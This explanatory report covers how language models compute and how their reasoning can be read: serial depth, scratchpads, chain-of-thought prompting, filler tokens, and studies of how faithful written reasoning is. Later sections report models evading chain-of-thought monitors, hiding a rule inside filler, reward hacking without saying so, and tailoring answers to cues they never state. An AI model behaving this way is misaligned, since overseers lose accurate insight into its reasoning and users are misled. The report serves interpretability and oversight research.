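# Chain of thought, scratchpads and activation steering as ways to read a language model's reasoning

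## How a language model computes, and where its reasoning can be read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, which their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model does intermediate work before it answers a question. Some of this work appears as readable text, and the rest is long lists of numbers inside the model that nobody reads directly.

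Researchers have developed techniques for exposing and changing both. Much of the motive is practical. Models now run code, browse the web and work on open-ended tasks without someone guiding each step. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things that overseers have to catch. A model's final answer often gives no sign of these, but the reasoning behind it might.

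### One prompt, followed through

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly completed it with "Austin".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) says this list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. From here on, the model works only with these vectors.

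The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and all the earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in information from those tokens. This is how the vector at the last word of the prompt, "is", can pick up information about Dallas and about capitals. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

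Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in, so every token has a running total that travels up the stack. That running total is the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, gives the update as

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + a + m$$

where x is a token's residual stream as it enters a layer, a is what attention adds to it, m is what the MLP adds, and the sum goes on to the next layer. The equation is a simplification. It leaves out some rescaling steps, and in the usual design the MLP works on the stream after attention has already added to it. But the plus signs are real, and a lot hangs on them. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all the layers above unless one of them cancels it, and an experimenter can slip in an extra term too, which is the idea behind steering vectors.

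In this report, an activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one token. After the top layer, a final matrix converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program samples a token from these probabilities (here, "Austin"), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a long answer takes thousands of them.

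### Why one pass runs out of steps

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Layer 40 can use the output of layer 39, but not that of layer 41. Attention also gives a layer access to earlier tokens, but only to what the layers below it computed for those tokens. A model can therefore do many computations in parallel in one pass, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence, when each step needs the result of the one before.

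The length of the longest such chain is the serial depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined this precisely using circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. They break a network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds, since four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then one. A toy network with two hidden layers of four units has a calculated depth of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the figures range from 4,490 for the smallest model they analyzed to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function is generally intractable.

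Their actual target is *opaque* serial depth, the longest path that does not go through anything a person can read. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of elementary operations and give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(17 + 4w + t)$$

Here L is the number of layers, w the base-2 logarithm of the length of each token's vector, and t the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens in the text, both rounded up. With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers (w = 12) and a text of 65,536 tokens (t = 16), the depth is 60 × (17 + 48 + 16) = 4,860. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Depth therefore depends mainly on the layer count, which has grown slowly. Among openly available models that write a chain of thought,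 Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

A model usually gets past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it samples is the result of a pass through all the layers, and the first layer can use that token on the next pass. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the next passes start from that sentence and can use all their layers to find the capital. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a standard transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones. Developers and researchers call the text a model writes on the way to its answer its chain of thought, whether a prompt asked for it (chain-of-thought prompting) or training produced it.

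Complexity theory offers some support for this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys the proofs. Essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. With enough written steps, transformers reach classes that most theorists believe to be much larger, and with unlimited steps they can simulate any computer program. The theorems concern idealised models on inputs that grow without bound, so they don't establish whether a given model needs written steps for a given question, and the model plainly doesn't need them for the Dallas question.

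A model could also reason through routes other than text. A designer can feed the model's final vector back in directly, without turning it into a token first, or can run the text through the same layers several times before each token (a looped transformer). *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. The question became a practical one in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a press report that OpenAI had built looping into its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is somewhat reassuring, because the jump would be much larger in a model that reasoned in vectors throughout.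 But OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

Any figure for opaque depth also depends on what we count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts its text over repeated passes. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if the material carried from one pass to the next is counted as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is counted as readable.

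### The text and the activations

How developers train a model affects whether its written reasoning means what it appears to mean. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of mostly human writing, and so picks up the ordinary meanings of words. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the score depends on solving hard problems, the model learns to write long chains of thought because they help. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with the method to mid-2023. Reinforcement learning rewards text that helps solve the problem, whether or not people can understand it,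 so it can weaken the tie to human usage that pretraining creates. In March 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that pretraining still shaped the chain of thought more, but warned that much heavier reinforcement learning might change that.

Text in ordinary English can leave out part of a model's reasoning. The word "Texas" appears in neither the Dallas prompt nor the model's completion, though the experiments below show that the model used it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but concede that the reader will miss some misbehaviour.

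The activations are the fuller record, since everything the model computes passes through them, but they are unlabelled. The 300th number in the list, for example, generally has no particular meaning, because, as Elhage and colleagues show, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. When researchers do find meaning, it tends to belong to directions that involve many of the numbers at once.

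A probe is the simplest tool for finding what a model represents in its activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents which state a city is in. She runs it on several hundred sentences about cities, half of them in Texas, and saves the activation at one layer for each sentence. Then she trains a small classifier on the saved activations. The classifier is usually a weighted sum, w · a + b, where a is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the sum is positive for Texas and negative otherwise. If it sorts new sentences correctly, the information was in the activations. A probe cannot show whether the model *uses* that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with Texas in her sentences, such as talk of oil or cattle.

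Lindsey and colleagues used a more complex method. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLP neurons, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features fed into which. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When Claude had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for the candidate rhyme "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line, so a reader could not have learned this from the text. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing.

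### Working, explanation and self-report

Models produce several kinds of text about their own reasoning, which relate to the computation in quite different ways, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable.

A model's working is the text it writes before its answer. Each later token depends on the text so far, so the working can help produce the answer. But it doesn't have to, because a model could compute "Austin" in the first pass and still write out the geography.

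If a user asks the model why it said "Austin", it will reply that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. The model writes this explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. It could still draw on a trace of the original computation, because attention gives later passes access to the activations of earlier tokens. But a model that had memorised the answer could produce the same explanation from its general knowledge of what good explanations look like, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which of these happened.

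A self-report is a claim about the model's own state or processing, such as "I was thinking of Texas before I answered" or "I am not sure about this". It can come at any point, including within an explanation. A good self-report depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. Testing this requires a way to measure or change the state without relying on the report.

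### Reading and intervening

Probing and tracing examine a model's computation without changing it. An intervention changes something partway through the computation to see how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the Dallas prompt in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that push towards naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

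This is much better evidence than the tracing alone that a Texas step sits between Dallas and Austin. The same study also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin running alongside that step, so it may not be the only cause. Interventions can also put a model into states it would rarely reach by itself. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, notably when the replacement was not a US state, and the stronger the intervention has to be, the weaker the evidence about how the model normally works. An experimenter can study written reasoning in the same two ways, by reading a chain of thought or by changing a line of it and seeing whether the answer changes.

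Any technique for reading a model's reasoning raises three questions. The first is what exactly it shows, which could be a sentence, a direction in the activations, or a pattern in the data used to train a probe. The second is whether the thing it shows caused the behaviour or only accompanied it. The third is whether the technique would still work if the model had reason to hide its reasoning. A method can do well on the first two and fail on the third. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sometimes evade monitors of its chain of thought when testers pushed it to, and says that auditing will need methods that look beyond the written reasoning.

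## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

In 2021 large language models could write short working programs, but GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this at least partly to models having to answer immediately, with the same number of layers for a hard sum as for an easy one. They kept the architecture unchanged and had the model write its intermediate results in a stretch of text, which they called a scratchpad, before giving the answer.

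### One addition, done both ways

If a language model answers 478 + 325 = 803 directly, with each digit as a separate token, it has to write the 8 first. The hundreds column alone gives 4 + 3 = 7. The extra 1 is carried from the tens column (7 + 2 = 9), which carries only because the units column does (8 + 5 = 13). If the second number were 321, the sum would be 799. The last digit of the question can therefore change the first digit of the answer, so the model has to work out every carry in one forward pass, before it writes anything.

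With a scratchpad, the model adds numbers from right to left, as children do at school. Here is the format from Nye and colleagues, extended to three-digit numbers. Each line lists the digits still to be added, then the part of the sum already found, then the carry after a "C".

| Line the model writes | Work needed to write it | What it saves the later passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 7 8 + 3 2 5 , C: 0 | Copy the question | Nothing yet |
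| 4 7 + 3 2 , 3 C: 1 | 8 + 5 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 | Adding the units, or looking at the 8 and the 5 again |
| 4 + 3 , 0 3 C: 1 | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1 | Working out whether a carry reaches the hundreds |
| , 8 0 3 C: 0 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, with no carry | All further addition |
| 0 8 0 3 | Put the last carry in front | Assembling the answer |
| 8 0 3 | Copy, dropping the zero | |

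No line takes more than one small sum. The 1 after each "C" does most of the good, because the next pass can read the carry from the text and needn't derive it. The leftover digits help too: the next column to add is always the last one on the line, so the model doesn't have to keep count of where it is. Nye and colleagues also expected writing to stop small errors from building up. An activation can hold something between "carry" and "no carry", but a written digit is either 0 or 1. (If the model writes the wrong one, of course, everything after it inherits the mistake.)

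Addition doesn't strictly require a scratchpad. A circuit could label all the columns at once by whether they produce a carry (a sum of 10 or more), pass one along (exactly 9) or stop it (8 or less). It could then find the carry into each column by checking the nearest column to the right whose sum isn't 9. This takes a fixed number of rounds, however long the numbers are. So models that failed at long addition hadn't learned a parallel method like this, though their architecture didn't rule one out.

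### The scratchpad experiments

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 100,000 addition problems of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved such problems, but models without one failed at every size. On problems of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while the accuracy of those with one rose with model size.

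The benefit of a scratchpad seems to come from writing the steps at the time of answering, rather than from the extra information that worked sums provide in training. The team took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad.

The next task was to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. Including intermediate steps in the examples raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a 137-billion-parameter model shown four examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

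The hardest task was to predict what a Python program would output. In the scratchpad version, the model wrote a trace listing each line of code as it ran and the value of every variable after that line. When trained on only 374 programming tasks, the model got 5.1% of the test tasks right with a scratchpad, compared with 10.3% when it answered directly. The team then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them, and trained it on the resulting traces. This raised the scratchpad score to 17.3%, and adding two more datasets raised it to 26.6%.

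The same results are early evidence that a model can reach the correct output after writing a trace with mistakes, which is a reason for caution when reading such text. With the small training set, 24.6% of individual test runs ended in the correct output but only 6.7% had a fully correct trace, so most correct outputs followed a flawed trace. With the most training data, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so the gap had nearly closed.

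### From training to prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They wrote eight maths word problems with solutions in ordinary sentences ("Roger started with 5 balls…") and put them in the prompt before the real question. The model continued the pattern and wrote out its own steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT models and of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It didn't help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

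Wei and colleagues also tested which parts of the prompt mattered. When the examples had the model write only an equation before its answer, accuracy on GSM8K improved little. Replacing the steps with as many dots as the equation had characters left accuracy about the same as with no steps, and so did putting the reasoning after the answer. The wording mattered less, since examples by three different annotators all worked. When they read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, the reasoning was sound in all but two. They called the chain of thought a window that suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but left open what the model actually computed.

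Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then prompted it again with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract the result. Their comparison includes the PaLM scores from Wei and colleagues, and also covers MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

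| Model and prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| GPT-3, eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| GPT-3, eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| PaLM, eight examples with answers only | – | 17.9% |
| PaLM, eight worked examples | – | 56.9% |

The phrase has to encourage reasoning. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Some of the study's other gains are smaller than they look. On a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 12.8% or 53.8% without reasoning, depending on how the prompt asked for the answer. Guessing gets about half right, so the lower score mostly reflects answers in the wrong form. With reasoning, the model scored around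 90% with either wording, which is still a big improvement.

Kojima and colleagues found no gain on commonsense questions, and later results have been similar. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain of thought had large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, answering directly was almost as accurate as using chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

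Scratchpads and chains of thought differ in format but use the same mechanism, in which the model attends to tokens it wrote in earlier passes. Some writers still treat them as different things. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, fairly describes the scratchpad as a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse, and the chain of thought as a sequence in which nothing manages the intermediate values. Neither format checks that one step follows from the last, as the survey points out for scratchpads.

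### Reasoning models

Prompting can only draw out a way of working that the model already has. In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested getting past this limit by rewarding a model for correct answers, so that it learns how to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before answering.

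OpenAI published little about the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in a report on its R1 models in January 2025. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. A program gives each attempt a reward r, mainly for whether the final answer is correct (or, for code, whether it passes tests). The training then compares each attempt with its group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

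Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive A more likely and those of the others less likely. Every token in an attempt shares the same A, so training reinforces a muddled paragraph in a right attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. The score does not depend on whether the text is a good account of the solution.

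DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with no worked solutions to imitate, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A prompted chain of thought from 2022 is typically a few sentences in the style of a textbook solution. As training went on, DeepSeek's model wrote longer chains, eventually thousands of tokens long, and began to recheck its steps and try other approaches without being shown how. Its text also mixed languages and was hard to read. For the released R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning instead of the original text. Most leading models now go through similar training.

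### What the theorems prove

The gains in these experiments could have come from training data or a lucky choice of prompts. Complexity theory gives a more basic reason why writing out intermediate steps should help: a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of intermediate steps it writes.

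Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before its answer. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve under that allowance. Then

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that with t written steps, the transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in about t steps. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. The right side means that the transformer can't solve problems that need more memory than roughly t + log n. A separate bound limits the transformer to what a Turing machine can do in about n² + t² steps, because computing each new token can involve all the earlier ones.

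If a model may write only about log n tokens for an input of length n, it gains little and still can't determine whether one point in a network of one-way streets is reachable from another, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. A number of tokens proportional to n helps much more, because the model can then simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Such a machine can track five cups through a long list of swaps. With about n² tokens, the model can solve the street problem. With a polynomial number of tokens (n³, say, or n¹⁰), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which computer scientists usually equate with the problems a computer can solve efficiently.

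The proof for finite-state machines works much like the scratchpad for addition. After each swap, the model writes one token for the current order of the cups. On the next pass, it reads that token, uses attention to fetch the next swap from the question, and writes the new order. For a Turing machine, each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it just wrote and which way it moved along its tapes. The model finds what a tape holds at a given position by using attention to look up the most recent step at which the machine was there.

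The constructions assume some things about the transformer:

- Its numbers gain digits as the text gets longer, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.
- Attention takes a plain average over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.
- For the Turing machine, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself.
- The model can select part of a vector before it rescales it, a slight generalisation of the usual design.

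The upper limits hold with or without the last three assumptions. Other assumptions give somewhat different theorems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) assumes fixed precision and shows that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in AC<sup>0</sup>, a smaller class than TC<sup>0</sup>, while T written steps suffice for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In its experiments, written steps greatly improved performance on serial tasks such as repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists about half a dozen modelling choices that such results depend on, including how the model encodes each token's position.

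The theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this doesn't imply training will find them. Later theory has begun to address this problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation, even if we count only problems that an idealised learner would pick up from examples of limited length. But companies' training methods differ from this idealised learner. The theorems also don't require the written tokens to make sense to a person, so the token for an order of the cups could be any symbol that the model uses consistently.

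### Filler tokens

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that meaningless tokens can help a language model after the right training. Wei and colleagues had found that dots did not help their models, which seemed to show that the words in a chain of thought matter.

In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13 the answer is yes, because in 75, 22 and 13 the first digits and the second digits each add up to 10. The team trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of these had a chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair, and the other half had dots in its place. With only dots before its answer, the model was right 100% of the time on lists of 12 three-digit strings. Models trained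 to answer at once got 66%, close to chance, even with five times as many passes through the data. Both kinds of model could learn the task on lists of six strings.

A dot carries no information about the question, but it has activations at every layer. One dot can attend to two strings and compute their sum, then check in the next layer whether some third string completes the triple. The other dots do the same for other pairs at the same time. The final token then attends to the dots to detect whether any triple was completed. To check this, the team froze the trained model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

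The training was hard to get right. Models trained only on dots, without written solutions, did no better than models that answered at once. The written solutions also had to split into independent pieces. When each step depended on the result of the previous one, as in most human reasoning, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) explains why by proving that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. Dots therefore let a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because every dot is the same whatever the model has computed so far. In the addition above, the next pass can read the carry from the written 1, but it couldn't from a dot. Still, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth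 Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that, at fixed precision, such tokens let a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

In 2024, the effect seemed limited to the laboratory, because commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. Newer models do benefit, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a test in which counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together. In the paper's own tests of DeepSeek V3, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations and from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", but only from 21% to 24% when the model had to recall two facts and add them.

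They then applied the model's final matrix to activations at the dots and found the intermediate values there. To test whether the model used these values, they replaced the stored attention data for the dots with data from a different question. On the one-fact questions with 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer outright 13% of the time. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared layer by layer in the same order as when the model answers at once, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the theory well, since even in a large model the dots seem to stretch out one pass rather than replace a chain of written steps.

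Not every gain from filler comes from hidden reasoning about the question, though. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including animal names and Fibonacci numbers, across 13 models and three tasks. The largest gain was 13 percentage points, but the effect varied with the model, task and kind of filler, and some fillers made performance worse. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them. Since those tokens had no access to the numbers in the question, the filler must have helped in some way other than by working on it, perhaps by shifting where attention went.

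The tokens in a chain of thought give the model the same extra room for computation as filler dots do, so a rise in accuracy when a model writes out its reasoning doesn't by itself prove that the sentences carried the reasoning. On most hard problems they probably carry a good deal of it, since Baherwani and colleagues found that filler never matched ordinary written reasoning. They also found that, with filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could make its output satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule while solving its main task as accurately as before, and the filler gave no sign of the rule. They tested this only on synthetic problems, and don't claim that a model could use filler to get real misbehaviour past a monitor.

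## Faithfulness of written reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought states what produced the model's answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A chain can help a model without describing how it reached its answer, since even meaningless dots can raise a model's accuracy.

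People often mistake other properties of a chain of thought for faithfulness. A chain is plausible if it convinces a reader, correct if its steps and conclusion are right, and complete if it leaves out nothing that affected the answer. Suppose a user asks, "Is 91 prime? My teacher says it is." (It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91.) Suppose also that an observer could see how the model decided. Each chain below then has only one of the four properties.

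| The chain is only | How the model decided | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | It went by the last digit and the teacher's word | "91 ends in 1, so it is prime." |
| Plausible | It went by the teacher's word | "2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide 91, so it is prime." |
| Correct | It remembered that 7 × 13 = 91 | "2<sup>90</sup> leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime." |
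| Complete | It went by the teacher's word | "The teacher says so, and every number ending in 1 is prime, so it is prime." |

The chain about 2<sup>90</sup> uses a valid test (for an odd prime the remainder would be 1), but few readers would find it convincing.

Experimenters seldom distinguish faithfulness from completeness. Many tests count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits one cause that the experimenter knows about. The tests must also be indirect, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with the chain. Lanham and colleagues list the lack of such a record as a key limitation of their experiments.

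### Planted hints

The easiest way to know a cause of a model's answer is to introduce it deliberately. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added a bias to the prompt, for example by suggesting a wrong answer. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their chains of thought rarely mentioned it, and instead gave other reasons for the new answer.

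Those models wrote chains because a prompt asked them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried planted hints on two reasoning models. The method is to ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and keep only the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted option. The score is then

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose chain mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

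If a hint changes 200 answers and the chains of thought for 50 of them mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones, so brevity does not explain why the hint was left out.

Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), reinforcement learning made models use the hints more, but the models mentioned this in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers raised faithfulness modestly at first and then stopped helping.

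Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option. One hint credited the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this option in an earlier conversation. Others placed the answer in the question's metadata, in an automated grader's key or in a stolen answer key. (A sixth only moved the option to first place, and had little effect.)

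The text-based hints changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the hint as a reason. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the new hints were more blatant, that the judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgment, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. It may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites Cornish and Rogers' test of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave like this,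 tests that use hints towards wrong answers make chains of thought look more open than they usually are.

A planted hint tests for one omission. A chain that mentions the professor and invents everything else will pass.

### The chain and the final answer

Many users read only the final answer, not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models gave the hinted answer.

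| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Chain and final answer | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The words appeared in 93% of the chains of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but in none of its final answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, which seems too strong. A final answer usually gives a short case for its conclusion, and a model can leave out the professor without hiding anything. The word search also probably overstates how often the chains acknowledge the hint. The list includes "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in ordinary reasoning, and a chain of several thousand tokens has many chances to include one. Still, a reader who sees only the final answer misses most of the evidence about the hint.

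### Cues that arrive through tools

In these experiments, the hint was in the user's message. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, any of which might sway it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, which tests whether the faithfulness of a model's reasoning depends on where the hint appears.

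Its 5,000 samples with cues ask for a view on questions with no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each cue points to the user's leaning, such as liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in her message or in the result of a tool call, and the wording is the same in both cases. It is either a plain summary of her views or raw material, such as her browser history, from which the model has to infer them.

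Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. The chain has to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They call the share of cue-following answers whose chains do this the verbalized commitment rate (VCR). Since a model that seldom follows cues has little to disclose, they combine it with the cue-following rate (CFR) to get the rate of unverbalized adoption:

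$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those have chains that state the decision to follow it, UAR is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. This means that in 30% of cases, the answer fits the user's politics but the chain doesn't state a decision to make it fit.

All 15 open-weight models in the study stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference in VCR between the two routes ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor reading comprehension doesn't explain the lower disclosure. The 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time, and models still disclosed less in their chains of thought about raw material they had rated as clear as a summary. UAR was also 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results on every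 model. OLMo rarely followed cues from tools, so its failure to disclose them did less harm than its VCR suggests.

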